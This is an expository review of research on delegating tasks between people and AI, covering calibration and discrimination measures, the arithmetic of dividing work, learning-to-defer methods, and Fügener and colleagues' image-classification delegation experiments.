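# Delegation between people and AI: how well each judges what it knows

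## What delegation and self-knowledge mean, and how they are measured

Delegation between people and AI means that one party gives the other a task to complete without first seeing the other's answer. Researchers in information systems, psychology and computer science study it because two parties who make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone, if each task goes to one who gets it right. Whoever assigns the tasks therefore has to judge beforehand who is likely to succeed at each one.

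An analyst at an insurance company might have ten tasks, including summarising a long contract, fixing a spreadsheet whose totals disagree, and writing a letter to a client whose claim the company has refused. She and an AI system could each do some of the ten well and would do others badly, so someone has to choose who does each task.

### Ways of sharing the work

The company could give the AI the whole list without involving the analyst. This is full automation, which involves no choice about individual tasks. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of self-driving cars at the levels that need no human oversight. The company could instead use the AI for advice. The AI would propose an answer to each task, and the analyst would decide what to do with it. Reliance means accepting such an answer after seeing it. *A Decision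 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make her own prediction and that she consults the AI's recommendation before she decides.

In human-led delegation, the analyst marks which tasks on the list the AI will do, without seeing any answers. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes people handing over individual tasks when they believe the AI can do them more effectively or efficiently than they can. In AI-led delegation, the AI gets the list first, completes some tasks and passes the rest to her. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested both directions in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). The working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, calls AI-led delegation "inversion".

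Published studies do not distinguish between these terms, so a reader comparing studies has to check what each one measured. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran an experiment with 240 participants and counted a participant as delegating when they accepted the AI's output instead of acting independently. They chose this label to contrast letting an answer stand with merely consulting the AI for ideas, and they point out that code editors and writing assistants present people with the same accept-or-reject choice. Under the definitions above, however, accepting the AI's output is reliance.

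The difference matters because an answer is evidence. If the AI's summary of the contract names the wrong client, the analyst can reject it without knowing how good the AI is at summaries. When she delegates, she has only her beliefs about herself and the AI. The difference also affects what counts as a good decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards for reliance that researchers often conflate. The first counts accepting the AI's answer as appropriate if the answer turned out to be correct, and the second if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The paper argues against the first because it depends on how things happened to turn out. The case against that standard seems even stronger for delegation, since the person decides without seeing the answer.

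A refusal to delegate is not always a misjudgement either. The analyst might write the refusal letter herself even though she knows the AI would write a better one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more broadly, as also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) draws on a framework in which willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may be especially reluctant to hand over morally consequential decisions.

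### Metaknowledge and three judgements

Metaknowledge is the ability to tell what one can and cannot do or answer correctly. In psychology, the word belongs with metacognition, the term John Flavell coined in the 1970s for people's knowledge of their own thinking. *Metacognition* (Yzerbyt, Lories and Dardenne, 1998) collects work in this tradition, including a chapter by Asher Koriat on "illusions of knowing" and the link between knowledge and metaknowledge. In the sociology of science, *Metaknowledge* (Evans and Foster, 2011) instead uses the word for knowledge about knowledge that researchers extract from large bodies of publications, such as how the prestige of institutions shapes the direction of research. Fügener and colleagues cite Lories as well as Evans and Foster for the ability to assess one's own capabilities, but only the psychological tradition is about self-assessment.

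Psychologists also distinguish monitoring, which is judging how likely you are to get a task right, from control, which is deciding what to do based on that judgment. *Knowing (Not) to Know* treats handing a task to an AI as a control decision. On that view, a person can be willing to delegate and follow a sensible policy, yet still hand over the wrong tasks because they misjudge how likely they are to get them right themselves.

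Three judgements are in play, and discussions of "trust in AI" tend to run them together:

- the person's judgement of her own ability ("I would find the error in this spreadsheet");
- the person's judgement of the AI's ability ("it would find the error");
- the AI's judgement of its own ability, usually in the form of a confidence score.

In human-led delegation, the person relies on her judgement of her own ability and of the AI's. Fügener and colleagues argue that her judgement of her own ability matters more, since someone who knows she would fail at a task loses nothing by delegating it. The simplest form of AI-led delegation needs only the AI's judgement of its own ability. A more ambitious version would also need the AI to estimate what the person can do, which Tomašev and colleagues expect of any AI that delegates.

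A person's confidence in an AI's answer can differ widely from the AI's own confidence in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up multiple-choice question. The model's internal confidence in its answer, which people never see in ordinary use, is 46%, but a person who has read the model's explanation puts the chance that it is right at 95%.

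An AI's confidence can mean either a number that researchers compute from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers, or a percentage that the model writes when asked, called its stated confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that studies consistently find that computed confidence tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

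### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual success rate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence *p*:

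$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how much higher confidence is on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. As *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* explains, a researcher can measure overconfidence by asking people, after a series of questions, what share they think they got right. Measuring discrimination requires a separate confidence rating for each question.

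Suppose the analyst, Ruth, and her colleague Tom face the same ten tasks, and both would get the same seven right and the other three wrong. Before starting, Ruth gives herself a 70% chance of getting each task right. Tom gives himself a 95% chance on each of the seven he will get right and 85% on each of the other three.

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which tasks to hand over. Tom is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 92% against a success rate of 70%, yet he ranks every success above every failure. Suppose they can each delegate to an AI that would get eight of the ten tasks right, including two of the three that Ruth and Tom get wrong. The AI fails on one task that they can do, so there is complementarity, meaning that each side gets something right that the other gets wrong. Ruth has no basis for splitting the list, so her best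 option is to hand over all of it, for eight correct answers. If Tom hands over every task he rates below 90%, he keeps his seven successes and the AI adds two, for nine correct answers.

Tom gets nine tasks right only if he, or someone who has seen his track record, knows that the line belongs at 90%. If he takes his own numbers at face value and compares his 85% with the AI's 80%, he keeps all ten tasks and gets seven right. Discrimination is enough to rank the tasks, but comparing his numbers with another party's chances requires calibration. Servajean and Servajean similarly note that when an AI reports its confidence to a user, poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, and a score with no discrimination carries no information.

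Tom's fault is easier to repair than Ruth's. Anyone with enough of his past results can relabel his scale so that 85% means "probably not", but relabelling can't help Ruth, because she always gives the same number. This is roughly why poor calibration in an AI is less alarming for delegation than it sounds. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often much more confident than accurate, and that a correction with one adjustable parameter, applied after training, fixed most of the problem on most of their datasets.

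### The scores

Three formulas recur in this research. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts *N* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In words: the typical gap between confidence and success rate, with larger bins counting for more (0 is best).

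The **Brier score** compares each forecast probability $f_t$ with the outcome $o_t$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

In words: the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened (0 is best).

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every success *i* with every failure *j*:

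$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S(c_i, c_j)$$

Here *S* is 1 if the success had the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With ten equal bins for the calibration error, Ruth and Tom score as follows.

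| | Ruth: always 70% | Tom: 95% or 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.22 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Tom's calibration error (ECE) is larger than his overconfidence because he is slightly underconfident on the seven tasks he gets right. ECE adds up the gaps in both directions, while the simple average lets them cancel. ECE also depends on the number of bins: with five instead of ten, his 85% and 95% confidence ratings fall in the same bin and his ECE drops to 0.22.

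Tom and Ruth have almost the same Brier score, with Ruth slightly ahead. This is a reason not to use the score alone to pick a delegator, since it mixes two properties. *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* separates them into a calibration term and a resolution term, where resolution measures how far success rates at different confidence levels spread around the average. Tom's calibration term is large (about 0.22), but so is his resolution (0.21, the maximum for a set with seven successes in ten), and the two nearly cancel because resolution is subtracted from the calibration term. Ruth has zero on both. The remaining 0.21 in each score depends only on the proportion of successes.

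Ruth's case matches an example in Brier (1950). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* considers ten weather forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say 30% every time. Brier's original formula adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so scores run from 0 to 2 and this forecaster gets 0.42, double Ruth's score. The actual forecasts in the example scored 0.19.

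AUROC came to this field from signal detection and medical imaging. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) measured how well one reader detected disease from the reader's ratings of 109 CT scans. The result was 0.893, meaning that a random abnormal scan looked more suspicious than a random normal one about 89% of the time. Studies of metaknowledge use the same calculation to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and some call the result "type 2" AUROC to mark the change. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues leaves out the half point for ties, and read literally it would give Ruth 0 instead of 0.5. Ties are common in practice. On one task, for example, Servajean and Servajean found that a language model used essentially two points of a five-point confidence scale.

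AUROC has a more serious problem when researchers use it to compare one party's self-knowledge with another's. Servajean and Servajean point out that the score depends partly on how well each party does the task, because the information that helps someone answer also helps them judge the answer. An AI could therefore beat people on AUROC simply because it is better at the task. To correct for this, they use a measure from psychology called meta-d′. It is based on d′, which measures how well someone separates the two kinds of item in a two-choice task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings reflect all the information available from the task. This correction matters a great deal when comparing who has better self-knowledge. Plain AUROC is probably still more useful for deciding who should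 do the spreadsheet, since it makes no difference to the analyst why the AI's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

### The claim about AI and people

The disputed claim that AI can judge what it knows and people cannot goes back to Fügener and colleagues. They found that people and an AI together did better than the AI alone only when the AI delegated to the people. There was no such gain when people delegated to the AI, which they attributed to people's poor metaknowledge. They found little sign that people were unwilling to use the AI.

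That is two claims, and either could be true without the other. The AI in those experiments was also an image classifier, which gives every possible label a score, whereas a language model produces text and may have to describe its confidence in words. For language models, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that findings on calibration are mixed and depend on the task, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which state their confidence are mostly overconfident. Neither result is enough to refute the claim about AI, because overconfidence can occur alongside a perfect ranking, as it did with Tom.

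## Theory: when handing over work pays

Fügener and colleagues named three conditions that must hold for a person and an AI to do better by dividing tasks than the better of the two would do alone. Each must do some tasks better than the other (complementarity). Whoever assigns the tasks must recognise which ones each does better, and must then follow a sound rule for handing them over.

Their case for expecting complementarity rests on Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people often can't describe the rules they use to solve a problem. An AI that learns from examples has to find its own rules, so it should fail on different cases than people do. This is plausible for photographs of dogs but isn't guaranteed in general. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that under some conditions no gain is possible. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent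 Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises two of these conditions: both parties' error rates are the same on every kind of case, or one party is at least as good as the other on every kind.

### The arithmetic of a divided list

When a person divides a list of tasks with an AI, every task ends up in one of two piles. The team's accuracy is therefore

$$A_{\text{team}} = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,b_{\text{handed over}}$$

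where *k* is the share of tasks she keeps, $a_{\text{kept}}$ is her accuracy on those, and $b_{\text{handed over}}$ is the AI's accuracy on the rest.

Suppose she divides the list alphabetically, so that her choice carries no information about who will be right. Her expected accuracy on the tasks she keeps is then her overall accuracy *a*, and the AI's on the rest is its overall accuracy *b*. The team's expected accuracy is *ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*, a weighted average that can't exceed the better of the two. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a similar result for two parties who both answer every question and settle disagreements by a coin toss. The pair's joint accuracy is the simple average of their individual accuracies.

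To see what self-knowledge adds, take 100 tasks on which the person would get 70 right and the AI 80.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If she knows exactly which tasks she can do, she keeps those 70 and hands the other 30 to the AI, which gets 25 of them right. The team scores 95 and misses only the five tasks that neither can do.

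Now suppose she recognises only half of her failures. She hands over 15 of the 30 tasks she would fail, and also 15 of the 70 she would get right, because she doubts herself needlessly. She keeps the other 70 tasks and gets 55 of them right. The AI can do 25 of every 30 tasks she would fail, so it gets about 12.5 of the first 15 right. It can do 55 of every 70 she would get right, so it gets about 11.8 of the second 15 right. The total is 79.3, slightly below the 80 the AI scores alone.

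Her self-knowledge is real, since handing over 30 tasks at random would have given 73. It just isn't good enough to pay. If *h* is the share of her failures that she hands over and *f* the share of her successes, the team's score is

$$70 + 25h - 15f$$

as long as her choice within each group has nothing to do with whether the AI would succeed. Handing over everything (*h* = *f* = 1) gives 80. Dividing the list beats that only if

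$$15(1-f) > 25(1-h)$$

Among the tasks she keeps, those that only she can do must outnumber those that only the AI can do. The example doesn't meet this condition, because only she can do 11.8 of the tasks she keeps and only the AI can do 12.5. If she had spotted one more of her failures, the team would have scored 80.1.

### Why the gain shrinks as AI improves

The left side of that inequality cannot exceed 15, the number of tasks that only the person can do. She can therefore add at most 15 points to the AI's solo score. Suppose a new AI also gets ten of those 15 tasks right and is otherwise unchanged. It scores 90 alone, and perfect self-knowledge still gives 95, so the largest possible gain drops from 15 points to five.

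The person with partial self-knowledge fares much worse. If she delegates as before, the team scores 81.4, almost nine points below the new AI alone. To beat the new AI, she would have to hand over 26 of her 30 failures, up from 16 with the old one. If the upgrade also changes which tasks she hands over, the team can score lower than it did with the old model.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated how far the gain has shrunk on a real task. Participants in their experiment judged whether factual statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2024. The best arrangement let the model decide the statements on which it was confident and gave the rest to people, and it was clearly more accurate than the model alone. In a revision of August 2026, they recalculated the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model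 two years newer. People would still judge some statements, though far fewer, and the result would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This estimate doesn't come from a new experiment; it combines the new model's assessments with the accuracy they had measured in the earlier participants. Fact-checking may also suit AI better than other work does.

### Certainty and the exact rule

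Fügener and colleagues recommend that a delegator do a task herself if she is certain of the answer and delegate it if she is not. She can follow this rule without knowing anything about the other party, because she loses nothing by handing over a task she would have failed.

That justification applies only to tasks she would fail, but she is usually also uncertain about some tasks she would get right. If she has a 60% chance of getting a task right and the AI has a 40% chance, the simple rule has her delegate it, which lowers expected accuracy by 20 percentage points. The rule can also have her keep a task she should delegate. If she treats a 90% chance as certain, she keeps the task even when the AI has a 98% chance.

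The exact rule compares the two parties' chances on the task at hand. If *p*(*x*) is the person's chance of getting task *x* right and *q*(*x*) is the AI's, then

$$\text{the person should do } x \text{ if } p(x) \ge q(x), \text{ and the AI otherwise.}$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for AI-led delegation, and the same comparison applies when the person assigns the tasks. The simple rule gives the same result if *p* is always 0 or 1, meaning that the person knows exactly which tasks she can do. When one party's time costs money, the comparison must include that cost. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert, whether a person or another model, is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee.

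Even when parties are perfectly calibrated, it is hard to learn their chance of success on a particular task. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied yes-or-no questions on which every party states calibrated probabilities. They proved that any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into one answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party.

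The rule "go with whoever is more confident" can fail. Suppose an investigator and an AI both estimate the chance of fraud in each of 20 insurance claims.

| Claims | Investigator's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | fraud |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | no fraud |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | no fraud |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | fraud |

The investigator puts the chance of fraud at 80% for 15 claims, 12 of which are fraudulent, and at 40% for five others, two of which are. She is perfectly calibrated, and so is the AI. If each calls a claim fraudulent when their own estimate is above 50%, each gets 15 of the 20 right. If they instead follow whichever of them is more confident about each claim, they get only 12 right, because the more confident one is wrong in all six disagreements. Her 80% is accurate on average over the 15 claims, but none of the three that the AI puts at 40% is fraudulent.

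Someone with records of both parties' past estimates could learn to side with the less confident one when the two disagree, and would get 18 right. Peng and colleagues argue that a guaranteed gain requires either such joint records or independent judgements, and nobody can ensure that a person and an AI judge independently.

Their theorem has one exception, in which the simple rule is safe. A calibrated party who is completely certain is always right, so the person can safely keep only the tasks on which she is certain and let the AI do the rest. This is the simple rule taken literally. The guarantee no longer holds if she also keeps tasks on which she is 95% confident.

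How often the parties disagree also limits what they can gain by combining their answers. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, combining their answers by confidence is unlikely to help, whatever the method. It could help if the correlation were 0.40. The formula behind these figures is exact only for accuracies near chance, so the cut-off is unreliable here. Even at 0.80, the two would disagree on 7.5% of scans, and someone who always knew which one was right would score almost four percentage points higher than either. But in the model, parties who share most of their errors disagree mainly when both are close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in choosing between them.

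### Learning to defer

A developer with joint records can train a model to decide which cases to pass on. Computer scientists call this **learning to defer**, and it grew out of work on systems that can refuse to answer. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best refusal rule for a pattern-recognition system. If a refusal is a fixed fraction *c* as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and it ignores what happens to the case after a refusal.

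Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody has to decide the cases the model refuses, and will be better at some than at others. They imagine a model that screens for melanoma and is often wrong about tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Their training objective therefore counts both the model's errors on the cases it answers and the doctor's errors on the cases it passes on. They proved that Chow's approach is the special case of theirs in which the doctor is equally reliable on every case.

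Mozannar and Sontag supplied a training method whose best solution is the exact rule. They give a classifier one additional output, "pass", alongside its outputs for the possible labels. For a case *x* with correct label *y* and expert's answer *m*, training minimises

$$L = -\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{pass}}(x)$$

where the scores *s* add up to 1. The first term pushes up the score of the correct label. The second pushes up the score of "pass", but only on cases that the expert got right.

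With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each label's score settles at its probability divided by 1 + *p*, where *p* is the person's chance of being right on that case. The score of "pass" settles at *p*/(1 + *p*). The denominators are equal, so "pass" has the highest score exactly when *p* is greater than the probability of the most likely label. For example, if that label has a probability of 0.7 and *p* is 0.8, the label scores 0.39 and "pass" scores 0.44, so the model passes the case to the person.

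Mozannar and Sontag show that when a classifier is too simple to learn everything, training it together with the rule for passing cases to the expert can work better than the easier method of training it as usual, estimating the expert's reliability separately and comparing the two. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier that can only draw a straight line, trained on all the cases, has to fit both groups at once and separates the labels in neither. If the developer trains it together with the passing rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly. The best model to pair with a person may therefore be worse on its own than the best model for full automation.

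Later work has strengthened the guarantees. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies models that can choose among several experts. It points out that training with the earlier losses may miss an error-free division of labour, even when the limited family of models being trained contains one.

Most of these methods assume that an expert is equally reliable throughout the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) question this assumption in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They made *p* depend on time as well as on the case, then tested the method on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy was between 0.9 and 3.5 points higher than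 with a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

They have not tested the method with working clinicians, and they point out that the model gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes on. If it stops passing cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered.

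The cases a person receives may also affect her beliefs and effort. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier deferral models leave this out. A doctor who knows that she sees only cases the AI could not handle may work differently from the doctors in the training records.

### Dividing limited human time

Learning to defer assigns each case to either a person or the AI. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (*Management Science*, published online October 2025), Fügener, Walzner and Gupta also let a person see the AI's advice before answering, and they limit the human time available. They call it augmentation when the person and the AI share a case this way, and automation when the AI works alone.

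The model has two kinds of complementarity. **Between-task complementarity** is high when people still perform well on the tasks that are hard for the AI. It favours automation, because the AI can do some tasks and people can do the others. **Within-task complementarity** is high when a person follows the AI's advice where it is right and ignores it where it is wrong, and it favours augmentation.

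Let *r* be the chance that correct advice turns a person's wrong answer into a right one, and *w* the chance that wrong advice spoils a right answer. With *p* and *q* as before, their joint accuracy on a task is

$$q\,[\,p + r(1-p)\,] + (1-q)\,p\,(1-w)$$

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta use this to derive two thresholds in their online appendix for the ratio of the AI's odds of being right to the person's. The AI should work alone if the ratio is above (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*), and the person should work alone if it is below *w*/*r*. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time, with *r* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.3, the AI should work alone when its accuracy is above about 84%. The person should work alone when the AI's accuracy is below 50%, and use its advice in between.

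These lines shift when human time is limited. When the AI does a task alone, someone is free to give a second opinion on a harder one. Automation can therefore be worthwhile even on some tasks where a person with advice would be more accurate.

To check the model, they used data from an August 2019 experiment in which crowd workers sorted 100 images into categories, some with an image classifier's recommendation and some without. The classifier alone got 77 right. They estimated how people's accuracy varied with the classifier's confidence, calculated the best allocation, and used the workers' recorded answers to simulate the outcome. With enough human time for one person per image, the best allocation left the 64 images on which the AI was most confident to the AI alone. It assigned one person with advice to each of the next 16, and a group of four or five people without advice to each of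 the 20 hardest.

| Arrangement | Gain over one unaided person per image |
|---|---|
| AI alone on every image | 8.9 points |
| One person with AI advice on every image | 11.7 points |
| The model's allocation | 19.5 points |

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta attribute 16.9 of the 19.5 points to the AI replacing people, 3.0 to the reuse of the time this freed, and −0.4 to augmentation, in which people and AI work on the same image. The gain therefore came from dividing the images well. Telling workers how certain the AI was made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that in fact-checking, showing people the AI's predictions on uncertain statements added a negligible amount once the AI had handled the ones it was confident about.

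The advantage disappeared where the arithmetic predicts. In the part of the data where the AI was clearly superior, full automation gained 25.9 points and the model's allocation gained 25.6. With low between-task complementarity, the gains were 9.4 and 9.1. The test also favors the model's allocation, because the researchers fitted and simulated it on the same 100 images and had several people's answers for the hardest ones.

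That simulation sorted the images by the classifier's confidence scores, so no worker had to judge their own ability or choose which images to keep. Theory can show how much self-knowledge a delegator needs, such as the 16 failures out of 30 in the example above, but not whether real people or models have that much.

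## The experiments that found AI delegating better than people

Fügener and colleagues tested whether real people and a real AI can judge their own abilities well enough to divide a list of tasks well. In August 2018 they recruited 449 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, and had each classify 100 pictures. They had run four more experiments by February 2021, and *Information Systems Research* published their article in June 2022. They make the strong claim that AI "knows what it knows well and what it does not".

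### Pictures, workers and a classifier

The pictures came from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, and showed everyday objects and animals. Workers saw each picture with ten possible labels, one of them correct, and 13 example photographs for each label. The labels for a picture of a poodle might include poodle, German shepherd, bulldog and Siberian husky. The job took just under an hour. Workers earned 50 cents plus five cents per correct answer, and another dollar if they afterwards estimated their number of correct answers to within five.

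The AI was Inception v3, a Google image classifier from 2015. It scores each of 1,000 possible labels and answers with the highest-scoring one. Fügener and colleagues treated each score as the chance that the label is right. They described the model as among the best available, but by 2026 it is outdated, and separate tests are needed to show whether newer models' scores are as good a guide to whether their answers are right.

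One group of workers classified every picture themselves. A second group could also hand a picture to the AI by pressing an extra button among the labels. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy from the start. They never saw its answers, but they earned the five cents whenever it correctly classified a picture they had given it.

In AI-led delegation, the AI kept a picture if its highest score was at least 0.717 and otherwise handed it to a person. The threshold was the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. If the AI's chance of being right is below that, a typical person should do better.

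The AI's delegation was simulated. The 146 workers in this group classified all 100 pictures, just like the people who worked alone. Fügener and colleagues then combined each worker's answers with the AI's, using the AI's answers for the pictures above the threshold and the worker's for the rest. This is a clean way to compare how well people and the AI choose which pictures to delegate, because everyone does the same work. It can't show how people would behave if they received only the pictures below the threshold. They might concentrate better on a shorter list, or they might become discouraged.

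| Arrangement | Workers | Average accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% | 74% |
| Human-led delegation | 154 | 74.0% | 76% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% | – |
| AI-led delegation | 146 | 87.0% | 87% |
| Ceiling: at least one of the two is right | – | 89.9% | – |

Fügener and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that people who could delegate to the AI would do better than people who couldn't. They did 2.4 points better, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people instead, the pairs beat the AI alone by ten points on average, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI would have done by itself. Any confidence threshold for delegating between 0.65 and 0.81 would have given more than 84% accuracy.

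Both the AI and the workers had plenty to gain from delegating. Of the 23 pictures that the AI got wrong, an average worker would have got about 13 right. Of the 28 or so that the worker got wrong, the AI would have got about 18 right. Perfect delegation by the AI could have added 12.9 points to its score, and its rule added 10.0. Perfect delegation by the workers could have added 18.2 points to their score, but their actual delegation added 2.3.

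### How well the AI chose

*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reports that the AI was right on 98.6% of the pictures it kept. With 100 pictures in total, that percentage is possible only if it kept between 69 and 74 and got exactly one wrong. It therefore handed over 22 of its 23 mistakes, along with at most nine pictures it would have got right. This far exceeds the standard in the previous section's 100-task example, where a person had to hand over 16 of her 30 failures to make dividing the list worthwhile.

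The AI's scores were also well calibrated, averaging 0.769 when it got 77 of the 100 pictures right. The workers overestimated their number of correct answers by an average of 8.0%, even though a dollar depended on the estimate. This fairly modest error concerns their calibration, not their discrimination.

The workers were right on 74.9% of the pictures they kept, compared with 98.6% for the AI. This comparison makes the workers look worse than they were, because they delegated so few pictures. In a later experiment with the same instructions, people delegated 13% of the pictures. Someone who can get 72 out of 100 pictures right and keeps 87 will be right on at most 83% of those, however well she chooses which to keep.

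The AI also had a harder task, since it had to find the right label among 1,000 while people chose from ten. On 94 of the 100 pictures, the right label was among its five highest-scoring ones. Giving it the workers' ten options could have raised its accuracy but not lowered it, because a right label that ranks first among 1,000 also ranks first among ten. Some of the ten points that people added may therefore reflect the shorter list rather than anything they could see that the AI couldn't.

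### Teaching people the rule

Fügener and colleagues considered three possible reasons why people delegated badly. People might not know which pictures they would get wrong, might not have found a good rule for delegating, or might not want to use the AI. To tell these apart, the researchers recruited 453 new workers and asked them to rate their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4.

One group of workers delegated however they liked. Another was advised to keep only the pictures they rated 4 for certainty and delegate the rest. For the remaining workers, software enforced the rule by sending the AI every picture they rated 1, 2 or 3. This enforced rule was the closest human equivalent of the AI's threshold.

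| Group | Pictures handed over | Average accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 13.1% | 74.8% | 77% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | 80% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 79% |

Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy rose only slightly. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048). Explaining the rule raised it by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Neither group's average accuracy differed reliably from the AI's 77.0%.

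To find out why so much more delegation achieved so little, Fügener and colleagues measured each picture's difficulty by the share of people working alone in the 2018 experiment who got it right. They split the pictures at 70%, which gave 59 easier and 41 harder ones.

On the easier pictures, people's certainty closely matched the difficulty. In the group without a rule, the regression line for average certainty falls from 3.9 for a picture that everyone gets right to 3.0 for one that three quarters get right. On the harder pictures, it falls only from 2.9 for a picture that 60% get right to 2.7 for one that 10% get right. Delegation followed the same pattern in both experiments, so people handed over a very hard picture about as often as a moderately hard one.

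In all three groups, people handed over the pictures they felt less sure about, and they adopted a sensible rule when they heard one. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but could not tell which hard pictures they would get wrong. They call this inability an unconscious trait, unlike reluctance, and argue that it fundamentally limits how well people can work with AI.

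### Feedback and blurred pictures

In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback would help people learn what they can't do. Some of the 289 workers saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each picture. They averaged 54.4% accuracy and delegated 12.4% of the pictures, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for workers without feedback. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

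This is a weak test because there was a problem with the sample. Workers given nearly the same instructions had previously averaged about 75%, and Fügener and colleagues blame the drop on carelessness during the pandemic. At least half of the workers in each group delegated no more than one picture in 100, although delegating every picture would have given them the AI's 77%. People paying so little attention would probably not learn much from any feedback.

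Better evidence comes from an experiment that Fügener and colleagues reported in 2019 but left out of the later manuscript. They gave some of 604 workers feedback on 50 pictures, then tested all 604 on 50 more. These workers performed normally, and feedback still didn't change their accuracy or how much they delegated.

In the same experiment, half of the workers could delegate during the last 50 pictures, and they scored 5.4 points higher than those who couldn't, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Fügener and colleagues nevertheless write in the published abstract that people did not benefit from delegating to the AI. It would be more accurate to say that people benefited but did not outperform the AI.

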